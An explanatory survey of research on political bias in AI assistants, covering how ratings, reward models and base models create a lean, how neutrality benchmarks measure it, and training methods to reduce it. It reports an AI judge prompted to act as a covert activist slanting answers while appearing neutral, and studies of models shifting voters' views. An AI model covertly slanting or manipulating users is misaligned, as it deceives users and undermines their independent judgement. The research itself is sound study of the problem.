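Training on one-sided comparisons can override a model's initial leanings. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. The questions covered six such cultural dimensions. For each dimension, the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side.

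The copies came to favour the side they were trained on in all six dimensions, even where the original model had leaned the other way. With supervised fine-tuning, they chose that side on nearly all new questions early in training. The preference spread to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, and to answers the models wrote in their own words. Preference training, with or without a separate reward model, had the same kind of effect in the models the researchers tested it on.

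The models also got worse at taking the other side when told to, especially with more training or a weaker drift penalty. Copies that failed to follow the instruction usually also failed to recognise which option matched the requested view. If political ratings work similarly, one-sided ratings could make an assistant volunteer one side's case and become worse at writing a speech for the other side on request.

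These comparisons were unanimous in the standard set-up, whereas raters are rarely unanimous about politics. The experiment is good evidence that ratings can reverse a model's lean, but it doesn't show how far a 60 to 40 split among raters would shift it.

### The lean inside the reward model

In the formula, scores depend only on the raters, but a reward model's scores can also reflect preferences from the language model it is built on.

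*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Llama. Researchers used each one to score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

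To find out how long such differences last, the researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped closing.

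In further runs, it took about 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. By that standard, PRISM's 27,172 comparisons would be far too few. Even 100,000 didn't close the gap between either of them and reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models from other developers still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their unusual training method may have preserved more of the original models.

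These differences can't come from the ratings, since both reward models in each pair learned from the same ones. Developers had already fine-tuned the starting models, but the researchers found the same pattern in versions trained only to predict text. What the result means for politics is less clear, because freedom and love aren't party positions and the study didn't measure whether any reward model leaned left or right.

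If reward models inherit political preferences in the same way, a base model's lean affects the assistant twice, once through the model being trained and once through the reward model. Suppose raters are evenly divided between left-arguing and right-arguing answers, so a developer who checked the ratings would find no bias, but the reward model has inherited a 0.3-point preference for the left-arguing ones. In the 70/20/10 example, left-arguing answers would outnumber right-arguing ones by 9 to 1 with β at 1, and by 31 to 1 with β at 0.2.

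### A left lean from training on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of short political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. They then scored the statements with three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on general preference data. All three models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

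That could mean that the raters leaned left, or that the underlying language models did. To remove the raters' politics from the data, the researchers next trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: scientific facts, claims checked against Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, on each dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

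Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. One was that the datasets contained political material, such as statements about climate change. They found some in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, but the lean remained after they removed it. The other was that false statements and right-leaning statements shared a style, for example by using "not" more often. They trained a very simple model that used only runs of three words. Its results resembled those of the larger models on the facts written by language models, but not on the other three datasets, so style may explain one of the four cases.

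The source of the rest is still unknown. The left-leaning statements in the test may have contained more true claims, or GPT-3.5 may have worded their claims more plausibly. The base models may instead have already associated accurate writing with left-leaning writing, so that training on facts brought out the association. The pattern varied by topic. Statements favouring labour unions and action on climate change scored well, but on taxation both kinds of reward model scored the right-leaning side higher. On the minimum wage, the researchers' regression implies a clear left lean in the three public models and almost none in those trained on facts.

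A reward model can therefore lean left even if no rater expressed a political preference, so its lean is weak evidence of its raters' politics. In both experiments larger models usually leaned further, but the three public models also differed in their data and training methods. The comparison among the Pythia models is less affected by such differences, though the largest had only 6.9 billion parameters.

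### When a model writes the ratings

Some preference data, such as Olmo 3's, contains no human judgements. When a single model judges the answers, its leanings don't average out as they might across a thousand people with different politics. If the judge picks the left-arguing answer over the right-arguing one 55% of the time, the left-arguing answer has a lead of 0.2 points. With β at 0.2, that lead would raise the ratio of left-arguing to right-arguing answers in the earlier example from 7:1 to 19:1.

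Many of the models that could serve as judges seem to lean left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of the eight models tested scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). A developer who used one of those seven as a judge might bring a left lean into the ratings, although a model that leans left in its own answers won't necessarily favour left-leaning answers when it compares other models' work.

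Models can also pass on a lean through non-political material. Liu and colleagues trained Llama models to lean towards one party, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They fine-tuned smaller models on these answers, and the smaller models picked up some of the lean whichever set they were trained on. The effect also appeared with groups defined by education and by religion, and it was weakest in the smaller Qwen model.

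Transfer through ratings could be weaker, because the students in that experiment imitated answers, whereas a judge only chooses between answers that other models wrote. Measuring it would require having people and an AI judge rate the same political answers, then training two copies of one model, one on each set of ratings, which none of these studies did.

### Does preference training add a lean or remove one?

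Early work suggested that the left lean came from the later stages of training. As Fulay and colleagues recount, Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models tended to lean somewhat to the right and that models moved left after fine-tuning. A natural reading was that raters, or the people who wrote the examples, had introduced the left lean. Work by Perez and colleagues, first released in 2022, had already shown that the lean was not uniform, with models giving right-leaning answers on some topics.

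Later studies make that interpretation less certain. Ceron and colleagues tested models at several stages of training with 239 policy statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They presented each statement in 72 combinations of wording and instructions and sampled 30 answers per combination. The Olmo 3 base model already took the same side as the finished assistant on the eight policy issues the statements covered, such as welfare, migration and the environment. Later stages of training changed how consistently it took that side.

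They also had a language model classify whether training documents supported or opposed each policy. Across the eight issues, the average correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models was 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For Olmo 3 the correlation was 0.91 to 0.92 at the base stage, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference training.

These correlations can't identify the source of the lean. Each is based on only eight data points, and the stances in the different pre-training datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would appear to match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative, not causal. Their data are also consistent with later training strengthening a lean. Only about 2.5% of the documents used after pre-training were politically engaged, compared with 5.4%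 of pre-training documents, but the later political documents were more one-sided. The fine-tuning examples took significantly stronger stances than the pre-training text on five of the eight issues, and the preference data did so on three.

Supervised fine-tuning may affect an assistant's political lean more than the ratings do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested open models at successive stages of training with 96 requests for a single word. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the share of answers matching the most popular choice among 105 other models rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, then changed little with preference training and reinforcement learning. The requests weren't political, and part of the increase came from the base model learning to answer at all.

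That last problem affects every comparison of a model before and after training. When Liu and colleagues gave their survey questions to three base models, each model chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Anyone who scored those answers as opinions would have measured the order of the options. Base models can show political tendencies in the text they write, but a questionnaire is a poor way to find them.

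Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, had models complete sentences instead of answering questionnaires. The study compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta trained as an assistant, using 84 openings that ranged from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is". The base model often took a side, though not always the same one. It called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The trained version set out several perspectives or described the policy.

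Tam also compared the models' internal activity. She had earlier used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the assistant's activity that separated Republican from Democratic text. Scores along this direction for the 84 openings had a range of 1.75 in the base model and about 0.40 in the assistant. Two openings, on the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal ACLU, set the base model's range, but the standard deviation also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07, so the narrowing wasn't limited to the extremes. Because the direction came from the assistant, Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as left or right, so the narrowing isn't a direct measure of partisanship.

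Tam's experiments with the models' internal activity suggest that training left the partisan patterns in place but largely stopped them from shaping the assistant's text.

The 70/20/10 example shows how this could be true even though the studies of finished assistants find a left lean. With β at 0.2 and an extra point for balance, the assistant gives a two-sided answer 97% of the time, and a reader would call it neutral. If a questionnaire rules out two-sided answers, the assistant picks the left-arguing answer seven times out of eight. Tam gives a similar explanation, that forced choices reveal a lean that open-ended requests don't. On this account, raters who rewarded balance made the lean rarer in ordinary use without reducing the ratio of left-arguing to right-arguing answers.

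Tam's comparison can't show that the ratings produced the balance. Between the two versions, Meta ran several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best of several drafts, and direct preference optimisation. The model could have learned balance from example answers that list arguments for and against, before any rater compared two answers.

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Scale could change the balance between the base model and the ratings in either direction. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that the gap between Llama and Gemma generally grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters, which would make the base model matter more. But large developers can also afford many more ratings, which would reduce its influence. Outsiders can't settle this for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because the companies don't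 release the models' weights. A developer could settle it by training copies of one base model on ratings from left-leaning raters, right-leaning raters and an even mix, then comparing all three with the base model.

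## How neutral are current assistants, and what do the tests measure?

Outsiders can't repeat a company's training, but they can question the finished assistant, and their results vary widely. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, and found that 80% of its answers gave only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model a score of 90% for even-handedness. Both results can be right, because the Post checked whether each short answer mentioned both sides, while Phan and colleagues compared how well the model served people who made opposite requests.

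### Forced choices

A forced-choice test makes a model agree or disagree with political statements and does not allow a balanced answer. Phan and colleagues report that David Rozado gave standard political questionnaires to 24 models and consistently got left-of-centre results. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

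These tests force a model to take positions and measure whether those positions average out at the centre. A score at the exact centre is weak evidence of neutrality, because a model could get it by strongly supporting a wealth tax and strongly opposing abortion. A left-leaning score is also hard to interpret, because forced choices can bring out a lean that open-ended requests don't, as Tam argued.

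Phan and colleagues cite work by Paul Röttger and others showing that models' answers to questionnaires of this kind change a lot when the questions are reworded. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) add that voters usually ask an assistant to do something and rarely ask for its position.

Some users do want a verdict, such as a voter who pastes a candidate quiz into a chatbot and asks it to fill in the answers. Danish researchers tested something close to this in February and March 2026 by having models from six families, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Forced-choice results are good evidence of how chatbots handle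 such requests, but they are poor evidence of how chatbots behave in ordinary conversation.

### Short answers to policy questions

The Post asked six models the same 30 questions and limited each answer to 30 words. Journalists then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, which Gab markets as a conservative chatbot, did so in half of its answers. With only 30 questions, the gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer.

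This tests whether a single answer covers both sides, which is hard to do in 30 words. A replication with two of the models relaxed the Post's conditions step by step. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
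| No instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row covers only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That rule removed a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. In the Post's test, only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, saying it could strengthen the economy. An answer that includes this argument counts as more balanced than one without it, even though opposition to conquest is hardly a left-wing position. The Decoder also points out that on some of the Post's topics, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

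With longer answers, counting sides has the opposite fault and can understate a lean, because a token mention of the other side is enough. Three paragraphs in favour of a minimum wage rise and half a sentence against it would count as both sides. The replication therefore also used model judges to score the answers to the contested questions more fully. GPT-5.5 presented both sides in 81% of its answers, but 73% of its answers showed at least some preference for the left. Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in every answer, and 30% of its answers showed such a preference. The Post's conditions made the models look far more one-sided than they are in normal use, but its simple count would have missed much of the remaining lean.

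### How readers see the answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had Americans judge the slant of the answers, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Polarization Research Lab reports that 10,007 people made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each, by comparing models head to head. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answers as left-leaning.

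This method measures whether both sides see an answer as fair. Its most persuasive result is the agreement between the parties, since Republicans' complaints alone might show only that partisans are quick to see bias against themselves. People also saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The same two companies were at the extremes of the Post's test a year later, which used newer models and scored them differently, so either result is less likely to be a quirk of its method.

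Asked about the death penalty, one model wrote that abolition promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or the possible deterrent effect, and readers saw the answer as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral presented strong arguments from both sides and pointed out that the states remain divided. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people found answers written under such an instruction less biased and of higher quality. The slant people notice therefore depends partly on the instructions a company gives its assistant, which the company can change without retraining the model.

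A slant may affect readers who don't notice it. Phan and colleagues cite a study by Yujin Potter and others in which 935 voters talked briefly with language models. The conversations reduced stated support for Donald Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters. This is evidence about neutrality of effect, which none of the other tests here measures.

### Questions with a slant of their own

Many users reveal their politics in how they phrase a question. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts covering 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral, to emotionally charged conservative wording. On border policy, one charged prompt includes the phrase "racist border militarization" and another includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

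A GPT-5 model scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the assistant's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. The test therefore combines several meanings of neutrality, but it is best suited to measuring uniform neutrality, because it shows whether the assistant applies the same standard whoever is asking.

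OpenAI found little bias on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. A test with only neutral questions would miss this difference. If the model amplifies liberal users' views more than conservative users', its answers can lean left overall even if they show no lean on neutral questions.

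OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, two older models, and says its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. These scores are useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.1 doesn't mean an answer is 10% biased. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity didn't score zero.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in 100 was biased. If only 0.1% were political, it would be one in ten. The estimate shows that bias is rare in typical use, but we can't tell whether it is rare when politics comes up without knowing what share of responses are political.

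### Matched requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. A Claude model judged whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
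| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

This test comes closest to measuring neutrality as the equal treatment of mirrored requests, but its score doesn't show which side a model favors. A model that scores 94% falls short on about 81 of the 1,350 pairs. The score would be the same whether the model served liberals better in all 81 or the failures were split evenly between the two sides, though only the first pattern is a political lean. A developer would have to report which side got the better answer to distinguish the two.

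The test conditions also differed between models. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the instructions a company gives its assistant before a conversation starts, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt included an instruction to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results, so small differences in the table don't show which company trained the more neutral model.

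Anthropic separately counted how often the answers acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35% and Grok 4 in 34%. A higher figure is better for questions that call for both sides, but not for requests to argue one side. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it had published an assessment of political bias for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025.

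### Framing and helpfulness

Two answers can be equally long and detailed but differ in tone. For example, an assistant might write that supporters of a higher minimum wage "point out" its benefits while opponents "claim" that it eliminates jobs. Phan and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, built a test called Polarized Contrastive Pairs to detect such differences. It contains 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model has to take both a positive and a negative position on each subject.

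In one example, the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and Islam. It gave a long list of harms linked to Christianity, from the cover-up of abuse to political authoritarianism. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws, movements and interpretations instead. Each answer would be defensible on its own, and the difference in treatment is clear only when someone compares them.

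The test produces two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge model reads both answers in a pair and looks for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats for only one side or demanding stronger evidence from it. It then rates the pair's bias as none, slight or frequent. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge reads each answer separately and rates it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Phan and colleagues average the ratings and convert them to percentages, where higher is better.

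Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model could do well on either one by behaving in an undesirable way. A model that hedges every answer treats both sides alike but helps neither. A model that enthusiastically adopts whatever position the user suggests is helpful, but the researchers consider each of its answers manipulative and expect it to score low on Sentiment Consistency.

That expectation goes beyond equal treatment. Two equally forceful speeches, one for each side, treat the sides equally, so a low score would be a penalty for each speech being one-sided. A developer who wants an assistant to write good speeches for anyone who asks might not consider that score a failure.

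Helpfulness Consistency has a different weakness. It measures the average level of help and doesn't compare the two sides, although its name suggests equal treatment. If the three marks count as 0, 50 and 100, a model that always helps the left and never helps the right would score 50%, the same as one that partially helps both.

### Four models in four tests

Four models appear in both the Post's test and the results of Phan and colleagues, who also ran newer models on Anthropic's paired prompts.

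| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (the Post; lower is better) | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 comes last in the Post's test but second on even-handedness. Grok 4.3 comes second in the Post's test and last on the other three measures. DeepSeek V4 Pro leads only on helpfulness.

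Gemini 3.1 Pro leads in three of the four columns, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is 73 points in the Post's test, only 2.5 for Sentiment Consistency and one for even-handedness. Its framing is also far from consistent. If the marks count as 0, 50 and 100, its score of 40.5% means that the judge found at least slight bias in at least 59% of pairs. Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers to the Post, which is compatible with that score because a model can mention both sides every time and still describe one more kindly.

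Scores can also change a lot between versions of the same assistant. Among the commercial models that Phan and colleagues name, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best Sentiment Consistency, at 47.4%, and Grok 4.3 had the worst. On Anthropic's pairs, Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's own test, while Grok 4.3 scored 53% in a test with a different judge and settings, so the change of model may not explain the whole drop. All the companies in the table have released newer models since these tests, and the scores are a poor guide to how the newer models behave.

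Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", and nearly 36% of those answers contained a factual error. The 90% figure doesn't show how many answers were politically biased, because an answer with a wrong date or a poor source would also fail.

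### Writing tasks in Swedish

Most of these tests use American topics and divide politics into two sides, but other divisions may matter as much. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased*, Ceren Budak, an expert on digital platforms and politics, warns that companies' decisions can introduce biases beyond partisan politics.

Sweden has eight parties in parliament, which gives researchers more positions to compare. Before the election of September 2026, Bruinsma and colleagues collected 97 policy proposals from three Swedish voting-advice websites and added ten items of their own. They combined each of these with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. Each combination had a plain version, a version that called the proposal a good idea and a version that called it a bad one. That made 24,717 requests for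 each of six models, or 148,302 in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts into six categories, five ranging from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it and one for refusals.

The table shows how many of the 107 items got the same kind of text in at least half of the plain requests.

| Model | Neutral or ambivalent | Only supportive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
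| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

OpenAI's model was the most balanced here, while GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided in the Post's test. These may be different models, but the result is consistent with the replication, in which GPT-5.5 became much more balanced when it could write longer answers.

No model mainly opposed any of the proposals, which included leaving the EU, leaving NATO, lowering taxes and making the rich pay more tax, so this can't be a consistent ideology. The wording of the plain requests probably explains part of it. The paper's example is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that follows it will argue for the euro.

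On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, as conservative parties want to do. Someone with firm views on gender would be unlikely to support both, so the models seem to have agreed with each proposal regardless of its content.

Comparisons between models on the same proposal are more reliable, because every model received the same wording. Grok scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repeal, placing it to the right of the others both times. It was also far more supportive of making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, scoring +1.22 against an average of −0.03. The Post found something similar in English. Grok often gave left-leaning answers, but it took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with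 Musk's public statements.

Bruinsma and colleagues also measured each model's distance from each party as the average gap between their positions. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest party to each of the six models, although the centre-right Moderates were almost as close to Grok. None of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the results as showing that the chatbots usually end up in the middle of Swedish politics.

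The method can make a cautious model look moderate, whatever its views. A party's position is scored ±1 for "agree" or "disagree" and ±2 for "completely agree" or "completely disagree", but never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on everything, putting it 1 point away from a party that always gave the milder answers and 2 points away from one that always gave the stronger answers. The party with the mildest answers would therefore be nearest, even if the model had never taken its side. Since most of the models often wrote neutral text, some of their closeness to the Social Democrats may come from this effect.

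The results still differ from those in the United States. In IssueBench, the American test from which the Swedish team took its writing tasks, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that political context plays a role, because Sweden is generally further left on issues such as taxes and welfare. But other explanations are possible. The Danish researchers, who had models take positions instead of writing texts, reached a much less reassuring conclusion in a country with similar politics.

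### The judges' idea of balance

In most of these tests, a language model judges whether each answer is balanced. Models are at least consistent with each other. On Anthropic's pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed about even-handedness with GPT-5 92% and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

Consistency is useful for tracking changes from one version of an assistant to the next, but it doesn't show that the judges are right. Models trained on similar text may share the same blind spots. Human disagreement can also be informative, because a test of political neutrality should partly measure whether conservatives and liberals agree that an answer is fair.

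Models given the same instructions can judge even-handedness by different standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as judges on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer only said that the issue was complex, or when one side got a clearly more persuasive case. Claude rejected such pairs. Using GPT-5 as the judge changed Llama 4's score more than any other model's.

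A judge can also have its own political lean. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles and found that they frequently labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2% of far-right content. A judge that made these errors would exaggerate an assistant's left lean and miss a right lean. One might have expected left-leaning models to make the opposite error and treat left-leaning text as normal, so researchers have to measure the direction of a judge's errors rather than infer it from the judge's politics.

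Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge the answers scored in their tables, including its own. They report that the models rank in the same order when other leading models are the judges, although judges differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias. Gemini's rank is therefore more reliable than the 40.5% figure, which would change with a stricter or more lenient judge.

Human readers aren't a neutral standard either, but researchers can recruit them from both sides and report each group's judgements separately, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did. Two human coders haven't finished checking 540 of Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish texts, so nobody knows yet how well Gemini 2.5 Flash distinguishes balanced Swedish texts from mildly supportive ones. The comparison between GPT and the other five models depends heavily on that distinction.

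## Can a written standard of neutrality replace the raters' judgement?

A model that can score answers for balance can also help train an assistant. The developer writes a description of a neutral answer, has a judge model score the assistant's answers against it, and rewards the assistant for high scores. The developer then doesn't have to combine the preferences of raters who disagree about issues such as the minimum wage. But someone still has to write the standard, and the judge model has to interpret it.

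### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. Their method, Political Consistency Training, has five steps.

1. Topics. The researchers took roughly 1,000 entries from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model kept about 500 that have a clear left and right position in American or Western politics.
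2. Prompts. They wrote 500 open prompts of the form "Tell me about" a topic. Another 500 ask how good or how bad a particular left-wing or right-wing position, policy or person is.
3. Anchors. For each open prompt, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers. For the first, its instructions were to act as a secret left-wing activist who seems neutral and makes no false claims, but slants the answer throughout. For the second, it acted as a right-wing activist.
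4. The sentiment judge. Gemini then compared Qwen's answers to the open prompts with the two anchors. It scored their framing from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), with 3 as balanced. It also gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for substance.
5. The helpfulness judge. For the one-sided prompts, Gemini scored from 0 to 5 how well the answer did what the user asked.

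A single run of reinforcement learning trained Qwen on both kinds of prompt. On open prompts, its reward was a framing score multiplied by a substance score. Balanced framing scored 4, a moderate slant 2 and a strong slant 1. The three levels of substance scored 0, 1 and 3.

| Framing | Little or no substance | Substance but no real conclusion | Substance and a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
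| Somewhat left or right | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly left or right | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The researchers multiplied the numbers, so an empty answer earns nothing and the model can't score well by saying as little as possible. If they had added them, an empty but balanced answer would have earned 4 points, the same as a detailed answer with a strong slant.

These rewards also favour answers that reach a conclusion. An answer about the minimum wage that leans somewhat left and reaches a conclusion earns 6 points, while a balanced one that ends by saying the debate continues earns 4. The conclusion can be nuanced, but it has to state a judgement. This could penalise the answers that did best in the study by Stray and colleagues, which gave each side a paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs.

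On one-sided prompts, the reward ranges from −4 to 2. An answer that sets out both sides when the user asked for one usually loses points. An answer earns the full 2 only if it takes the requested position, cites specific evidence and shows awareness of strong counterarguments.

Phan and colleagues combine the two kinds of training because either one alone would reward a shortcut, which is also why their test has two scores.

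Training never directly compares the answers to two mirrored requests. Instead, the judge pushes all the model's answers towards the same ideal, which should lead the model to treat both sides equally. This works only if the judge applies the same standard to left-wing and right-wing arguments.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
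| Even-handedness on Anthropic's paired prompts | 82% | 98% |

After training, this fairly small model did better on all three measures than every commercial model Phan and colleagues tested. Its framing was still far from even, since a score of 61.5% implies that at least 38.5% of pairs showed at least slight bias.

GPT-5.5, which did the scoring, was not the judge used in training, so the result doesn't just reflect the training judge's preferences. With three other judges, Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45.2% to 59.8%, and the trained model still came first. But the test resembles the training, because one of its five wordings, "Tell me how good X is", also appears in the training prompts. The model improved with the other wordings too, and when the test asked for a paragraph, for example, Sentiment Consistency rose from 32.2% to 64.8%. Anthropic's prompts differ more from the training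 data, so the gain there is better evidence that the model learned something general.

The training made the model more even-handed, but it still preferred left-leaning policies when forced to choose. Phan and colleagues had it choose between American policy proposals and placed it on an axis based on politicians' simulated preferences, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney is at +9.5. The training moved the model from −8.1 to −5.0.

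### Labelling biased feedback

A developer may already have feedback from people with a political lean. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping this feedback and telling the model what kind of evaluator produced it. After training, the developer describes a better evaluator and hopes the model will adapt to that description.

In the researchers' political experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 3,240 pairs of prompts, following one of four editorial profiles that ranged from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on these answers. One copy was trained with the correct profile label on each prompt, another with a random label, and a third with no label. They then gave the first copy a label that was not in its training data, "UNBIASED", and tested it on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs.

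| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, told to be unbiased | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned with random labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The random labels didn't help, so the benefit came from the labels' content and not from the extra text. But the slanted answers had reduced even-handedness by 32 points, and correct labels recovered only 15 of them, so a developer would do better to avoid slanted data where possible. Harris and colleagues caution that Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the results, may favour the style of a closely related model.

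A developer could try the same idea with ratings by labelling each rater's picks with their politics and later asking the model for answers that an unbiased rater would prefer. The political experiment doesn't test this, because its models learned by imitating finished answers. A second experiment rewarded a model for agreeing with users about simple sums. With correct labels, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, down from 47.9%, although three of the nine runs failed to learn the intended behaviour.

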